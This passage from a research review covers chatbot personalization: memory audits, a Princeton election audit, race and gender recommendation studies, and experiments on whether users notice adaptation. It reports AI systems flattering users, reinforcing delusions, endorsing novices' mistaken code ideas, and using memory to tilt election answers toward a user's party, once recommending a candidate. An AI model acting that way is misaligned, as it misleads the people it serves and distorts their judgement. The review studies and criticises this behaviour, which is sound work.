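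Anthropic has also reported in its economic research that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. Claude could be adjusting its register to the user, but the match could also arise because technical questions need more technical answers.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, covered 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. Mirroring the user's tone and formality was one of the behaviours that distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the two Opus models. The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations, but they are a reason not to assume that WildChat's results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 apply to current chatbots.

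Claude's tone also varied with the language of the conversation. It expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and emphasised accuracy and rigour most in English and Russian. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, although they relied on Claude to label all three. According to Anthropic, two people who asked for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality.

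The language a user writes in is also a clue to where they come from, and the study doesn't separate the effects of language and apparent origin. Claude might be following the conventions of written Hindi, making an assumption about Indian users, or reflecting uneven training data. Anthropic has not yet studied whether signs of a user's age, profession or region also affect the values Claude expresses.

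## Audits of people's own chatbot accounts

The WildChat users talked to a version of ChatGPT that probably had no access to their earlier chats. With an ordinary account, the chatbot may have years of conversations to draw on. A field audit tests how this affects its answers. Researchers write a set of questions, people put them to their own accounts on the live product, and the researchers collect the answers. Everyone sends the same words, so any difference beyond chance should come from the information the product has about the person.

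### Why the programming interface is not enough

In many chatbot tests, researchers send prompts directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). This method is cheap and easy to control, but the model receives little besides the prompt. The chatbot product people normally use adds the provider's own instructions and may add memory and account data. It can also filter replies or pass a sensitive conversation to a different model.

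Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared conversations through the API with conversations in ChatGPT itself. They had a third model play a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API, and the same number in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand. The research assistants graded each reply for good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

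GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, a benchmark recorded about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from GPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated those scenarios in October under the same model name, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin.

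The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the graders agreed only moderately. But memory can't explain the gap between the API and ChatGPT, because the researchers used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

A larger comparison supports this. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interfaces, using new accounts with memory turned off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' hidden instructions to the API prompts changed some results but did not reliably close the gap, so outsiders can't easily use the API to reproduce how the chatbots behave.

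These findings also mean that differences between the answers users get and the API's answers can't all be assumed to come from personalization. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind, in which the answers 800 users got from ChatGPT and Gemini differed meaningfully from those the models gave without any user history. Some of that difference may come from product features that are the same for everyone. Comparing the same account with memory on and off avoids this problem.

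### How memory fills

Users put little into a chatbot's memory on purpose. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examines 2,050 memories that ChatGPT saved about people who had donated their data, nearly all of them in Europe or the United States. The researchers searched the user message that preceded each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases (4%).

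Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages for commands to remember something, allowed for misspellings, and found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of the memories without such a command. Both figures depend on lists of trigger words. A search for "remember" would miss "call me Sam from now on", and a search for "save" could wrongly count a question about how to save a file. Such errors would have to be very common, though, for users to have requested most of the memories.

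In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's goals, beliefs or fears, and 35% of participants had memories containing health information. These percentages are approximate because an AI model labelled the memories, and its labels for personal data agreed with those of human annotators 74% of the time. About 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written.

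A chatbot's memory of a user can be accurate and still be misleading later. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes turned a passing symptom into a lasting diagnosis. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied how personalization changed the software that ChatGPT wrote for 20 people. Participants who looked through ChatGPT's memories of them generally found them accurate, but several noticed entries that were out of date or came from a one-off conversation.

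These studies examined individually saved memories. The system OpenAI introduced in 2026 builds its profile of the user from whole conversations, so an even smaller share of what it stores probably comes from users explicitly asking it to remember something.

### The Princeton election audit

In spring 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the way chatbots present news. That autumn, Princeton's CITP ran an audit that included questions about election news. Between 31 October and 3 November, just before the US midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT.

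A browser extension then sent the questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about where candidates stood on an issue or what had happened at a rally. Others were about the administration's record or how to vote, such as which Senate candidate a Texan worried about the cost of living should support. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, saw the four answers to each question in random order, without being told which had used memory. They rated each answer's slant on CITP's seven-point scale, where a negative score means the answer favours the Democrats.

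An answer with memory on and one with memory off differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with memory off differed from each other (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Answers with memory on also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

The second result has weaker statistical support but is more informative about personalization. Adding any text to a model's context might make its answers more variable, even if the text has nothing to do with politics. A shift in the answers toward each user's own party, Democratic or Republican, is much harder to attribute to irrelevant text.

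The slant was seldom explicit. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. Both were given with memory on, but that could easily be a coincidence. If half the answers used memory, as the design implies, two answers picked at random would both have used it about one time in four.

CITP found no substantial difference in sources or tone and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, so memory affected framing as this report uses the term. The evidence for this is partly by elimination, because the judges rated each answer's overall slant rather than its emphasis specifically. CITP also found that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

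In two of the published examples, the answers moved toward the user's side when the chatbot had memory, but only one became more partisan. For an Ohio Republican whose main concern was prescription drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to a balanced 0 with it. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, it went from 0 to a one-sided −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Both changes were many times larger than the average.

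The comparison probably misses some of the ways ChatGPT uses information about its users. With memory off, the model often still has access to the user's name, approximate location and some data about how they use the product. If any of this information affects an answer, it could do so with memory on or off, and the comparison would not show the effect. The judges may also have recognized some answers that used memory because they mentioned something personal, although participants could hide such details before sharing the answers.

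CITP presented all these results as preliminary. It reposted them on 18 November with the same figures, and a fuller report with further experiments and audits was still to come.

### What the shift means for one user

The average shift of 0.10 standard deviations can be translated into what one user might see. Suppose that slant scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in both settings, and that answers with memory on are on average 0.10 standard deviations closer to the user's side. Now pick one answer at random from each setting. The difference between them has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the personalized answer leans further toward the user is

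Φ(0.10 / √2) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The personalized answer would lean further to the user's side in about 53 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if memory had no effect.

A user who wanted to detect the shift would need a great many answers. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number required in each setting is

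*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570.

At one question a day in each setting, that would take more than four years. The user would also have to score every answer without knowing which setting it came from.

This calculation is idealized, because real scores come in steps and many pairs would tie. It also assumes the user's questions vary in slant as much as the audit's. If someone repeated one question and the answers varied half as much, about 390 answers in each setting would be enough. CITP could detect the shift with 160 people because it pooled their answers and compared replies to the same question in the same account.

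A small average shift can also include a few large changes. If memory moved one answer in ten by a full standard deviation and did not change the other nine, the average shift would still be 0.10 standard deviations. The Michigan Democrat might well have noticed that an answer recommending a candidate was odd. But without the memory-off version, they could not have known that ChatGPT would otherwise have given a balanced answer.

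A shift too small for any one person to notice could still matter if it reaches many voters. CITP cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. The audit measured what ChatGPT told people, but not what they then believed or how they voted.

Bisbee and colleagues found consistent pandering when they had AI models play partisan users in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Those simulated users revealed their outlook during the conversation, so the chatbots could respond to what they had just said. In the Princeton audit, every participant's chatbot got the same question, so any clue to the participant's politics had to come from memory or account data. The audit is therefore better evidence of adaptation to the person, and probably a better guide to what happens when someone opens a new chat and asks a single question.

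### Recommendations by race and gender

*Personalization Double Binds*, an earlier and larger audit, looked mainly at recommendations. Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in April and May 2025, with each group split evenly between Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants turned personalization on, pasted 13 questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. The questions included requests for films, cuisines, haircuts, dating apps, credit cards and neighbourhoods.

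Most comparisons between groups showed no significant difference. The clear exception was haircuts, for which both chatbots gave men and women different suggestions. Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender. There was preliminary evidence that it showed men cards with slightly higher annual fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. Neither chatbot varied its haircut suggestions much by race, or its film suggestions much by race or gender.

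The recommendations often hardly varied. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer about cuisines. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people and Vietnamese food to one.

The dating apps show how hard it is to tell personalization from other variation. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini never recommended apps for specific groups, such as Grindr, when they queried it through the API, and they took this as a sign that ChatGPT was personalizing a little. But of the 60 people to whom ChatGPT recommended Grindr, which mainly serves queer men, only two identified as queer men. At most 14 of the 60 were queer, whatever their gender, because only 14 queer participants received any app of this kind, so if ChatGPT was inferring sexual orientation, it did so very inaccurately. The product may instead have produced more varied lists than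 the API, as comparisons of the two would suggest.

The chatbots may have adapted to individual users even though the study found few differences between groups. A chatbot that gave horror films to horror fans and comedies to comedy fans would be personalizing heavily, but men and women would get similar lists if their tastes were similar. The study could also have missed small effects. With 200 men and 200 women, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, which is almost three times the shift in the Princeton audit.

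Participants also did not repeat the questions with personalization off, so the source of the differences is unclear. The haircut suggestions might have come from the chatbot's memories of the user, the name on the account or, for Gemini, the user's search history.

### Stated identities and real accounts

Wang and colleagues also used two common laboratory methods to test the models behind the same chatbots. In one, the prompt included a name strongly associated with a race and gender, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller. In the other, the prompt ended with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black."

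With the second method, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of users described as Black and 6% of those described as white. It recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no women. Gemini's recommendations followed nearly the same pattern. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of its 400 users, 200 of whom were Black. Even allowing for sampling error, this implies a rate below 3% among similar Black users.

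Such a large gap has several possible explanations. "Keep in mind that I am Black" is close to an instruction to use the information, and a model might reasonably treat it as one. In real accounts, ChatGPT may not have had information about most users' race. It may also have had that information but treated it as irrelevant to a request for films, or given more weight to other stored information. The field study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded what the chatbot had inferred about each participant.

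But if ChatGPT had had information about the race of one in five Black users, and had responded to it as it did to the stated identity, about 40 of the 200 Black participants would have been offered *Black Panther*. At most one was, so the laboratory figure doesn't predict what happened in ordinary use in 2025. It could still apply to someone who states their race in their custom instructions, which the model would receive in every chat.

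### Changing products and willing participants

Neither audit measured register, such as whether the chatbot used simpler words with one person than another. Wang and colleagues analysed the listed items, such as five films, without the explanations around them. CITP recorded the length of answers, but its measure of tone covered the language about each candidate, not whether ChatGPT was warm or condescending toward the user. The audits therefore can't show whether the style matching found in transcripts, or the condescension found in some experiments, also occurs when a chatbot draws on a person's stored history.

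The models in the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are long out of date, and ChatGPT's memory has grown since. A chatbot that had little information about its users in 2025 may have much more now. But *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks from chatbot memory, excluded Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study.

The participants were also volunteers. Wang and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and most were between 25 and 44 and probably more experienced with technology than average. The researchers told everyone to turn personalization on, so the results include people who might normally leave it off. CITP's participants had to install an extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. People with revealing chat histories may have been less willing to do that, and memory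 may change their chatbots' answers the most.

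## Experiments on whether users notice

The Michigan Democrat's case suggests that a user could find an answer odd without knowing that memory had shaped it. Noticing adaptation can therefore mean several things, and experiments that ask users about it don't all measure the same thing.

The rent control example illustrates four kinds of noticing. The sixteen-year-old might see that her answer differs from the property manager's. She might conclude that the chatbot wrote it that way because of her. She might work out which trait it was responding to, such as her age rather than her parents' tenancy. She might also realise that the answer never mentioned landlords taking flats off the market.

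People can do one of these without the others. A reader who knows some economics might spot the missing argument but assume the chatbot made a mistake rather than tailored the answer. Another might think an answer was tailored to them when everyone gets the same one.

Researchers usually rely on a manipulation check, in which they ask participants whether they perceived what the experimenter varied. Typically they ask whether a chatbot's replies felt personal, which measures two things at once: whether participants noticed a difference and whether they thought it was due to who they are. None of the experiments below tested whether people could name the trait the chatbot had adapted to, and they provide only indirect evidence on whether people notice what a chatbot leaves out.

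### Matching a user's style

Research on unnoticed mimicry by machines predates today's chatbots. In *Digital Chameleons*, published in 2005, Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had people in virtual reality listen to a computer-controlled figure presenting an argument. The figure either copied the listener's head movements four seconds later or replayed another participant's. People found the copying figure more persuasive and rated it more favourably, although they generally didn't detect the copying. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues later asked participants to tell a person from a program by movement alone. Participants did worse than chance when the program copied them, apparently because they took their own movements as the sign of a human partner.

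If written style worked the same way, a chatbot that matched its users' wording would win them over without their knowing why. Brandt and Wang tested this in *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) with 162 American adults, who each chatted with a companion bot for ten minutes. One version of the bot had a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. Before each reply from the other version, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as to use a casual, social tone. Participants didn't know which version they had.

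Participants rated the style-matching bot as adapting less to the way they were talking than the fixed bot did, with average scores of 3.74 and 4.14 out of 5. The difference is 0.48 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). They were also less satisfied with the matching bot (*d* = 0.35) and found it less humanlike and less personal.

Brandt and Wang suggest that users respond to coherence and don't perceive matching directly. A bot whose manner shifts from one reply to the next may seem to have no stable character, and so feel less attentive. They did not test this hypothesis. Their questionnaire asked whether the bot had kept a consistent style, but they don't report the answers.

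A simpler explanation is that the matching system barely worked. Average style matching between user and bot did not differ significantly between the two versions. Brandt and Wang call the matching bot objectively more adaptive because its score held steady during the conversation while the fixed bot's fell. But a language model with a fixed instruction can still pick up wording from the user's messages, as the transcript studies found. Both bots were probably adapting, and participants may have been right that the fixed one did so at least as well. Brandt and Wang insist that this was not a failed manipulation check, but the similar averages make a failure hard to rule out.

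The system also had weaknesses. It ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and based its instruction about tone on the rates of pronouns and articles in five chat messages. Those rates are noisy, so the instruction could change when the user's style had not. Some users may also have preferred a moderately formal bot to a casual one.

Bailenson and Yee's design suggests a way to separate these explanations. Some participants could talk to a bot that follows style instructions computed from a stranger's messages. Its style would vary as much as the matching bot's but wouldn't match the participant's. If people disliked both bots equally, the variation would explain the dislike.

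The finding about satisfaction also has weaker support than the one about perceived adaptiveness. Satisfaction was one of seven main outcomes, and none of the seven differences between the two styles would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The lower rating for adaptiveness came from a separate check (p = 0.003).

Other evidence suggests that people can notice when a chatbot matches their tone. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes 22 people who talked to a humanlike chatbot called Day over several sessions. Fifteen appreciated how it matched their tone, and 16 noticed it adjusting to their feedback. One participant, who had been giving curt answers, was surprised when Day asked for more.

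These participants mistook some of Day's built-in behaviour for learning. Day was designed to persist when anyone gave evasive answers. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's strategies, 11 participants viewed its adaptation more critically, though 16 still believed that it had adapted to them. People may therefore notice style matching when they have repeated conversations with a chatbot and a researcher asks about them, but they may also mistake its standard behaviour for adaptation to them.

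Personality is a subtler basis for adapting style. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week. For each moment, GPT-4o could write up to eight messages encouraging the person to exercise, half of them using the person's Big Five personality scores. Participants saw the messages for each moment together, in random order, and rated every one. Using the scores made no detectable difference to how personal, appropriate or engaging they found individual messages.

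Participants who happened to receive a larger share of personality-matched messages did rate their messages as more personal and less generic overall. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the effect may build up through exposure, as rapport does between people. But the shares ranged only from 40% to 57%, or roughly 10 to 15 of the 26 or so messages each person received.

The researchers also did not assign those shares at random; they resulted from the models' decisions about when to send a message. Most of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, so a few generous raters with slightly higher shares could produce such a pattern. The lack of an effect on single messages is the firmer result, but it may have occurred because every message could draw on the person's mood, plans and surroundings, leaving personality with little to add.

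### Shifts in position

Users should notice a change of stance more easily than a change in function words. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues recruited 266 people and assigned each person one of 50 contested topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A third read a fixed statement against their view. The rest spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to start from the opposite position. In the personalized version, GPT-4o also received the participant's demographic details, self-description, related opinions and written argument on the topic.

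People's opinions changed only slightly more after a debate than after reading the statement. GPT-4o's position shifted by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalized one, usually from opposition toward the middle. Most of the shift therefore occurred without any personal profile, in response to what people wrote in the debate. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shift, but the 0.29-point difference is uncertain. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

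Participants rated how similar the chatbot's position was to theirs at the beginning and at the end. Jiang and colleagues report that people perceived much less convergence than had taken place. However, they measured the actual gap on a five-point scale and the perceived gap on a nine-point one. Dividing each change by the full length of its scale makes them roughly comparable:

| Narrowing of the gap | Standard chatbot | Personalized chatbot |
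|---|---|---|
| Measured, in points out of a possible 4 | 1.77 (44%) | 1.91 (48%) |
| Perceived, in points out of a possible 8 | 2.32 (29%) | 2.92 (36%) |

By this calculation, participants perceived about two-thirds of the narrowing with the standard chatbot and three-quarters with the personalized one.

Even that underestimate is uncertain. To measure GPT-4o's final position, the researchers gave it the transcript after the debate and asked for a rating and a written argument, which participants never saw. If GPT-4o conceded more there than in the chat, participants may have judged the chat quite accurately.

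Participants rated how sycophantic the chatbot was on a nine-point scale, giving the standard version 4.6 and the personalized version 4.4, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence that people overlook sycophancy caused by personalization, because the two versions hardly differed in how much they gave in to participants. The study was also too small to reliably detect a difference in ratings of less than about 1.1 points. Jiang and colleagues add that more than half of participants reported sycophantic tendencies, but that figure includes people who chose the neutral midpoint.

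Experiments on sycophancy create a clearer contrast, because researchers build one assistant to agree with users and another not to. These experiments test whether people notice a biased stance but not whether they notice personalization, since the agreeable assistant would side with anyone who sent the same message.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those whose model affirmed their actions judged themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

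In their written reflections, participants described the sycophantic model as objective or unbiased 7% of the time and the other model 8% of the time, which is not a significant difference. This suggests that the sycophantic model's constant agreement did little to stop people from seeing it as impartial. The figures don't show that most people saw it that way, since most didn't mention objectivity at all.

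In the same experiments, the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Participants could have noticed this omission, since they knew there was another side to the story. Their higher quality ratings for the sycophantic model suggest that the omission didn't trouble them, but don't show whether they noticed it.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to find the faults in two machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. With the endorsing chatbot, participants performed significantly worse and over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions, compared with 3% with the correcting one.

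Yet participants rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. Another 21% noticed a difference but attributed it to depth, formatting or tone. So at most two of the 24 could have identified the excessive agreement.

These participants could compare the two chatbots, but not well, because they used them on different problems and the researchers had designed both to behave alike whenever the user was right. Novices could have seen that one chatbot was withholding corrections only if they already knew their ideas were wrong, in which case they wouldn't have needed the corrections.

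People seem able to perceive agreement with their own opinions when researchers ask about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, giving both the same instructions on tone and formatting. The researchers used participants' perceptions and an analysis of the replies to confirm that each version behaved as intended. Recognising agreement when asked is easier than mentioning it unprompted in an interview, which may partly explain why these results differ from Bo and colleagues'.

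### Remembered facts

The best evidence that people recognise personalization comes from a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The 992 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The chatbot started afresh each day for the control group. It received summaries of each person's earlier conversations for the memory group, and a profile based on a long questionnaire about their background, personality, values and hobbies for the survey group.

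After the final session, participants rated four statements about the assistant, including whether it seemed to know them well and whether its responses were generic. On a seven-point scale, the combined score for personalization was 0.80 points higher in the memory group than in the control group (*d* = 0.67) and 0.94 points higher in the survey group (*d* = 0.79).

Those effects are substantial, but the groups still overlap considerably. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the memory group would give a higher score than one from the control group about 68% of the time, compared with 71% for someone from the survey group. Some people in the control group evidently felt that their chatbot knew them, understandably, since it could use anything they had told it earlier in the same conversation.

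Recognising the personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent. Both ratings rose over the five days, by similar amounts in all three groups. In an exploratory count, personal disclosures increased faster in the memory group, although its members did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. If that result holds up, people can recognise that a chatbot is adapting to them without noticing how they are changing in response.

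After the first session, people in the memory group (*d* = 0.35) and the survey group (*d* = 0.41) were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so this result calls for caution about the whole comparison.

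Akbulut and colleagues point out in a footnote that both personalized chatbots started with different instructions from the control chatbot, which may explain the difference. The similar drop in both groups supports this explanation, because only the survey group's chatbot had stored information about its user at that stage.

The recognition result is also harder to interpret because the personalized chatbots were instructed to avoid generic answers and match the user's tone, while the control chatbot had no equivalent instructions. Participants may therefore have been responding to tone and specificity as well as to remembered facts. Giving the control chatbot the same instructions but no stored information would have separated these influences.

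The personalized chatbots were also instructed to work details about the user into their suggestions without stating the information they had. One example in the instructions was to suggest a Thai restaurant's extra-hot papaya salad to someone who likes spicy food. The user can easily recognise their own preference in such a reply, even though the reply never mentions it.

The trial covered only attributes that people had stated, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't ask the models to infer others. The results therefore don't show whether users would notice a chatbot treating them as wealthy, for example, because of how they wrote. Participants had also completed a detailed questionnaire about themselves beforehand, which may have made them more alert to personalization than ordinary users, who may not know what their chatbot stores.

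*PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent that interprets its users' emotions, suggests what people treat as evidence of personalization. Participants associated personalization with relevant memories and with corrections that lasted. One said the agent remembered their new habit of going to a café after work and called it "a very good change". However, twelve participants reported that the agent forgot things, and one said it treated an event from three days earlier as current.

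Participants rated the agent's learning over time at 5.37 out of 7, although its error in judging how positive or negative they felt did not fall significantly (p = 0.087). The agent may have improved a little, but participants' ratings of its learning were not a good measure of how well it read their emotions.

### Having something to compare

The experiments differ in how many versions each person saw, as well as in the kind of noticing they measured:

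| Study | Versions each person saw | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Wang | One | Whether people felt the bot was adapting to their way of talking |
| Hofer and colleagues | Up to eight messages per situation | Whether matched messages felt more personal |
| Jiang and colleagues | One | Whether people detected a change of stance during a debate |
| Cheng and colleagues | One | Trust and perceived quality; any mention of objectivity |
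| Bo and colleagues | Two, on different tasks | Whether people detected a difference; indirectly, whether they missed the absent corrections |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One | Whether people felt the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies |

Someone who sees only one version has to rate it against their expectations. They might give the fixed companion bot 4 out of 5 for adapting because it was far more responsive than their bank's chatbot. Random assignment still makes the group averages comparable, so a difference between groups means the versions felt different on average. But equal averages don't show that people can't tell two versions apart, because no participant saw both.

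A more direct test would show people two answers to their own question, one personalized for them and one for somebody else, and ask which was theirs. Guessing would be right half the time. About 200 independent judgements would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 60%. This test would measure whether people can recognise personalization when they can compare answers. Users normally see only one answer, so researchers would still need single-version experiments to find out what people notice in everyday use.

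Knowing what to look for also helps users notice changes. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, and most noticed the changes. One reported that raising "Decency" turned the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". But a quarter said that the sliders had little effect, and they may have been right if some settings barely changed the replies.

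People may recognise references to facts about themselves but miss changes in a chatbot's style or stance. This fits the DeepMind trial, the personality-matched messages and the novices who overlooked a chatbot's agreement. It fits less well with the people who appreciated Day's tone-matching, or with the debaters who noticed most of GPT-4o's change of position. The experiments also differed in how much they changed, and several days of remembered conversations may alter a chatbot's replies more than a list of personality scores does.

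Whether users notice adaptation may depend more on whether they have something to check it against than on whether it changes facts, style or stance. Users know their own tastes and history, so they can recognise them in a reply. GPT-4o opened each debate by opposing the participant, who could then judge later concessions against that opening position. The novices had no such baseline because they didn't already know the right answer. People without a baseline may also mistake ordinary responsiveness for adaptation to them, which could explain why the fixed companion bot scored so well. The personality-matched messages may be an exception, since participants saw them beside unmatched ones, but not if personality hardly changed the wording.

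To test these explanations, researchers would need to vary remembered facts, style and stance separately, keep the changes similar in size, and give only some participants a comparison. The debates are a poor guide to whether people would notice political slant in their own accounts, because the average slant the Princeton audit found was much smaller than GPT-4o's change of position, and a user who asks a single question has no opening position to compare the answer with.

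## Surveys of what users know and want

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each person saw 20 of 60 possible questions to a chatbot and ticked those for which they wanted "automated personalization", which the instructions defined as wanting an answer different from what others might receive.

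| Question to the chatbot | Wanted a personalized answer |
|---|---|
| What to make for dinner tonight | 66% |
| What to say about strengths and weaknesses in a job interview | 63% |
| Good historical fiction to read | 49% |
| What to do if a landlord won't return a deposit | 36% |
| The symptoms of high blood pressure | 31% |
| The first woman to win a Nobel Prize | 31% |
| Python code for calculating a factorial | 21% |

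Participants wanted personalization for 48% of questions that called for a subjective answer and 34% of those that called for an objective one. But nearly a third wanted it for the Nobel Prize question, which has the same correct answer for everyone. They may have wanted simpler wording or extra background, or ticked the box carelessly. The survey doesn't show which, because participants could say only that an answer should differ, not whether its register, framing or facts should. The only example they saw was a birthday message that rhymed for a user who liked rhymes, so many may have been thinking of style.

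Wang and colleagues compared these wishes with their audit of real accounts and concluded that chatbots usually personalized recommendations more than users wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps. But they reached this conclusion by comparing the share of people who wanted a personalized answer with the share of recommended items outside the five most common. These percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether chatbots personalize too much or too little.

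### The double bind

For each question they had ticked, participants chose which of their characteristics the chatbot should consider. Black participants wanted answers tailored to their race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for white participants. Women wanted answers tailored to their gender for 23.0% of questions, compared with 19.9% for men.

The groups that wanted more of this tailoring were also more worried about stereotypes. These are average levels of worry on a scale from 0 to 10:

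| Worry | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Overly generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Wang and colleagues call this a personalization double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A Black woman who turns personalization on risks getting answers based on stereotypes about Black women. If she turns it off, she may get answers designed for a default user who is unlike her.

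The evidence for the second worry is weaker because the question about generic answers began with a leading statement. The statement was that internet users tend to be more educated, suburban, wealthy, and Asian or white, and that unpersonalized answers might be aimed at those users. This could have made Black participants more worried. The question about stereotypes had no such introduction. A double bind also requires the same person to have both worries, and the averages don't show how many people did.

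A chatbot could avoid part of the problem by adapting to users' individual tastes instead of their group membership. Someone who often cooks Ethiopian food could get Ethiopian recipes without the chatbot considering their race. But users generally can't choose which of their traits a chatbot uses, and it may infer race from the recipes anyway.

The groups' different worries about stereotyping had little effect on what people said they would do. More than half of each group said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalization, including those based on chat history and on whatever the company knew about them. Every group cited privacy most often as a drawback, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this shared concern may have outweighed the differences over stereotyping.

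### What users know about memory

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 audit, 68% of the ChatGPT users said they hadn't known about its memory bank, the list of saved memories. Of the 238 people whose bank contained entries, 55% hadn't known about it. Among the Gemini users, 67% didn't know that it could use their search history to personalize answers.

By contrast, 17 of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?*, a much smaller and more recent study, were familiar with ChatGPT personalization. People can know that ChatGPT personalizes answers without knowing that they can open a list of what it has saved.

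Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed the memory summary by default instead of the list of individual entries. More people may now know that ChatGPT remembers information about them, but those who check may learn less about exactly what it has stored.

Users who know that a chatbot has memory may not understand how it works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27. Some thought memory lasted only within one conversation, and some thought the company used their chats to retrain the model. Others correctly described a system that selects or summarizes information, though often without much confidence. Many said they didn't know, and one participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature.

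Users' beliefs about chatbot memory affect what they do. Some open a new chat to make the chatbot forget a mistaken instruction, but this may not work if the chatbot carries information between chats. Someone who thinks every chat starts afresh has little reason to suspect that an old conversation influenced a new answer. Even a user who understands how memory works may not notice its effect on a particular answer, so surveys of awareness don't measure how many people detect personalization.

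### Whether experience changes their minds

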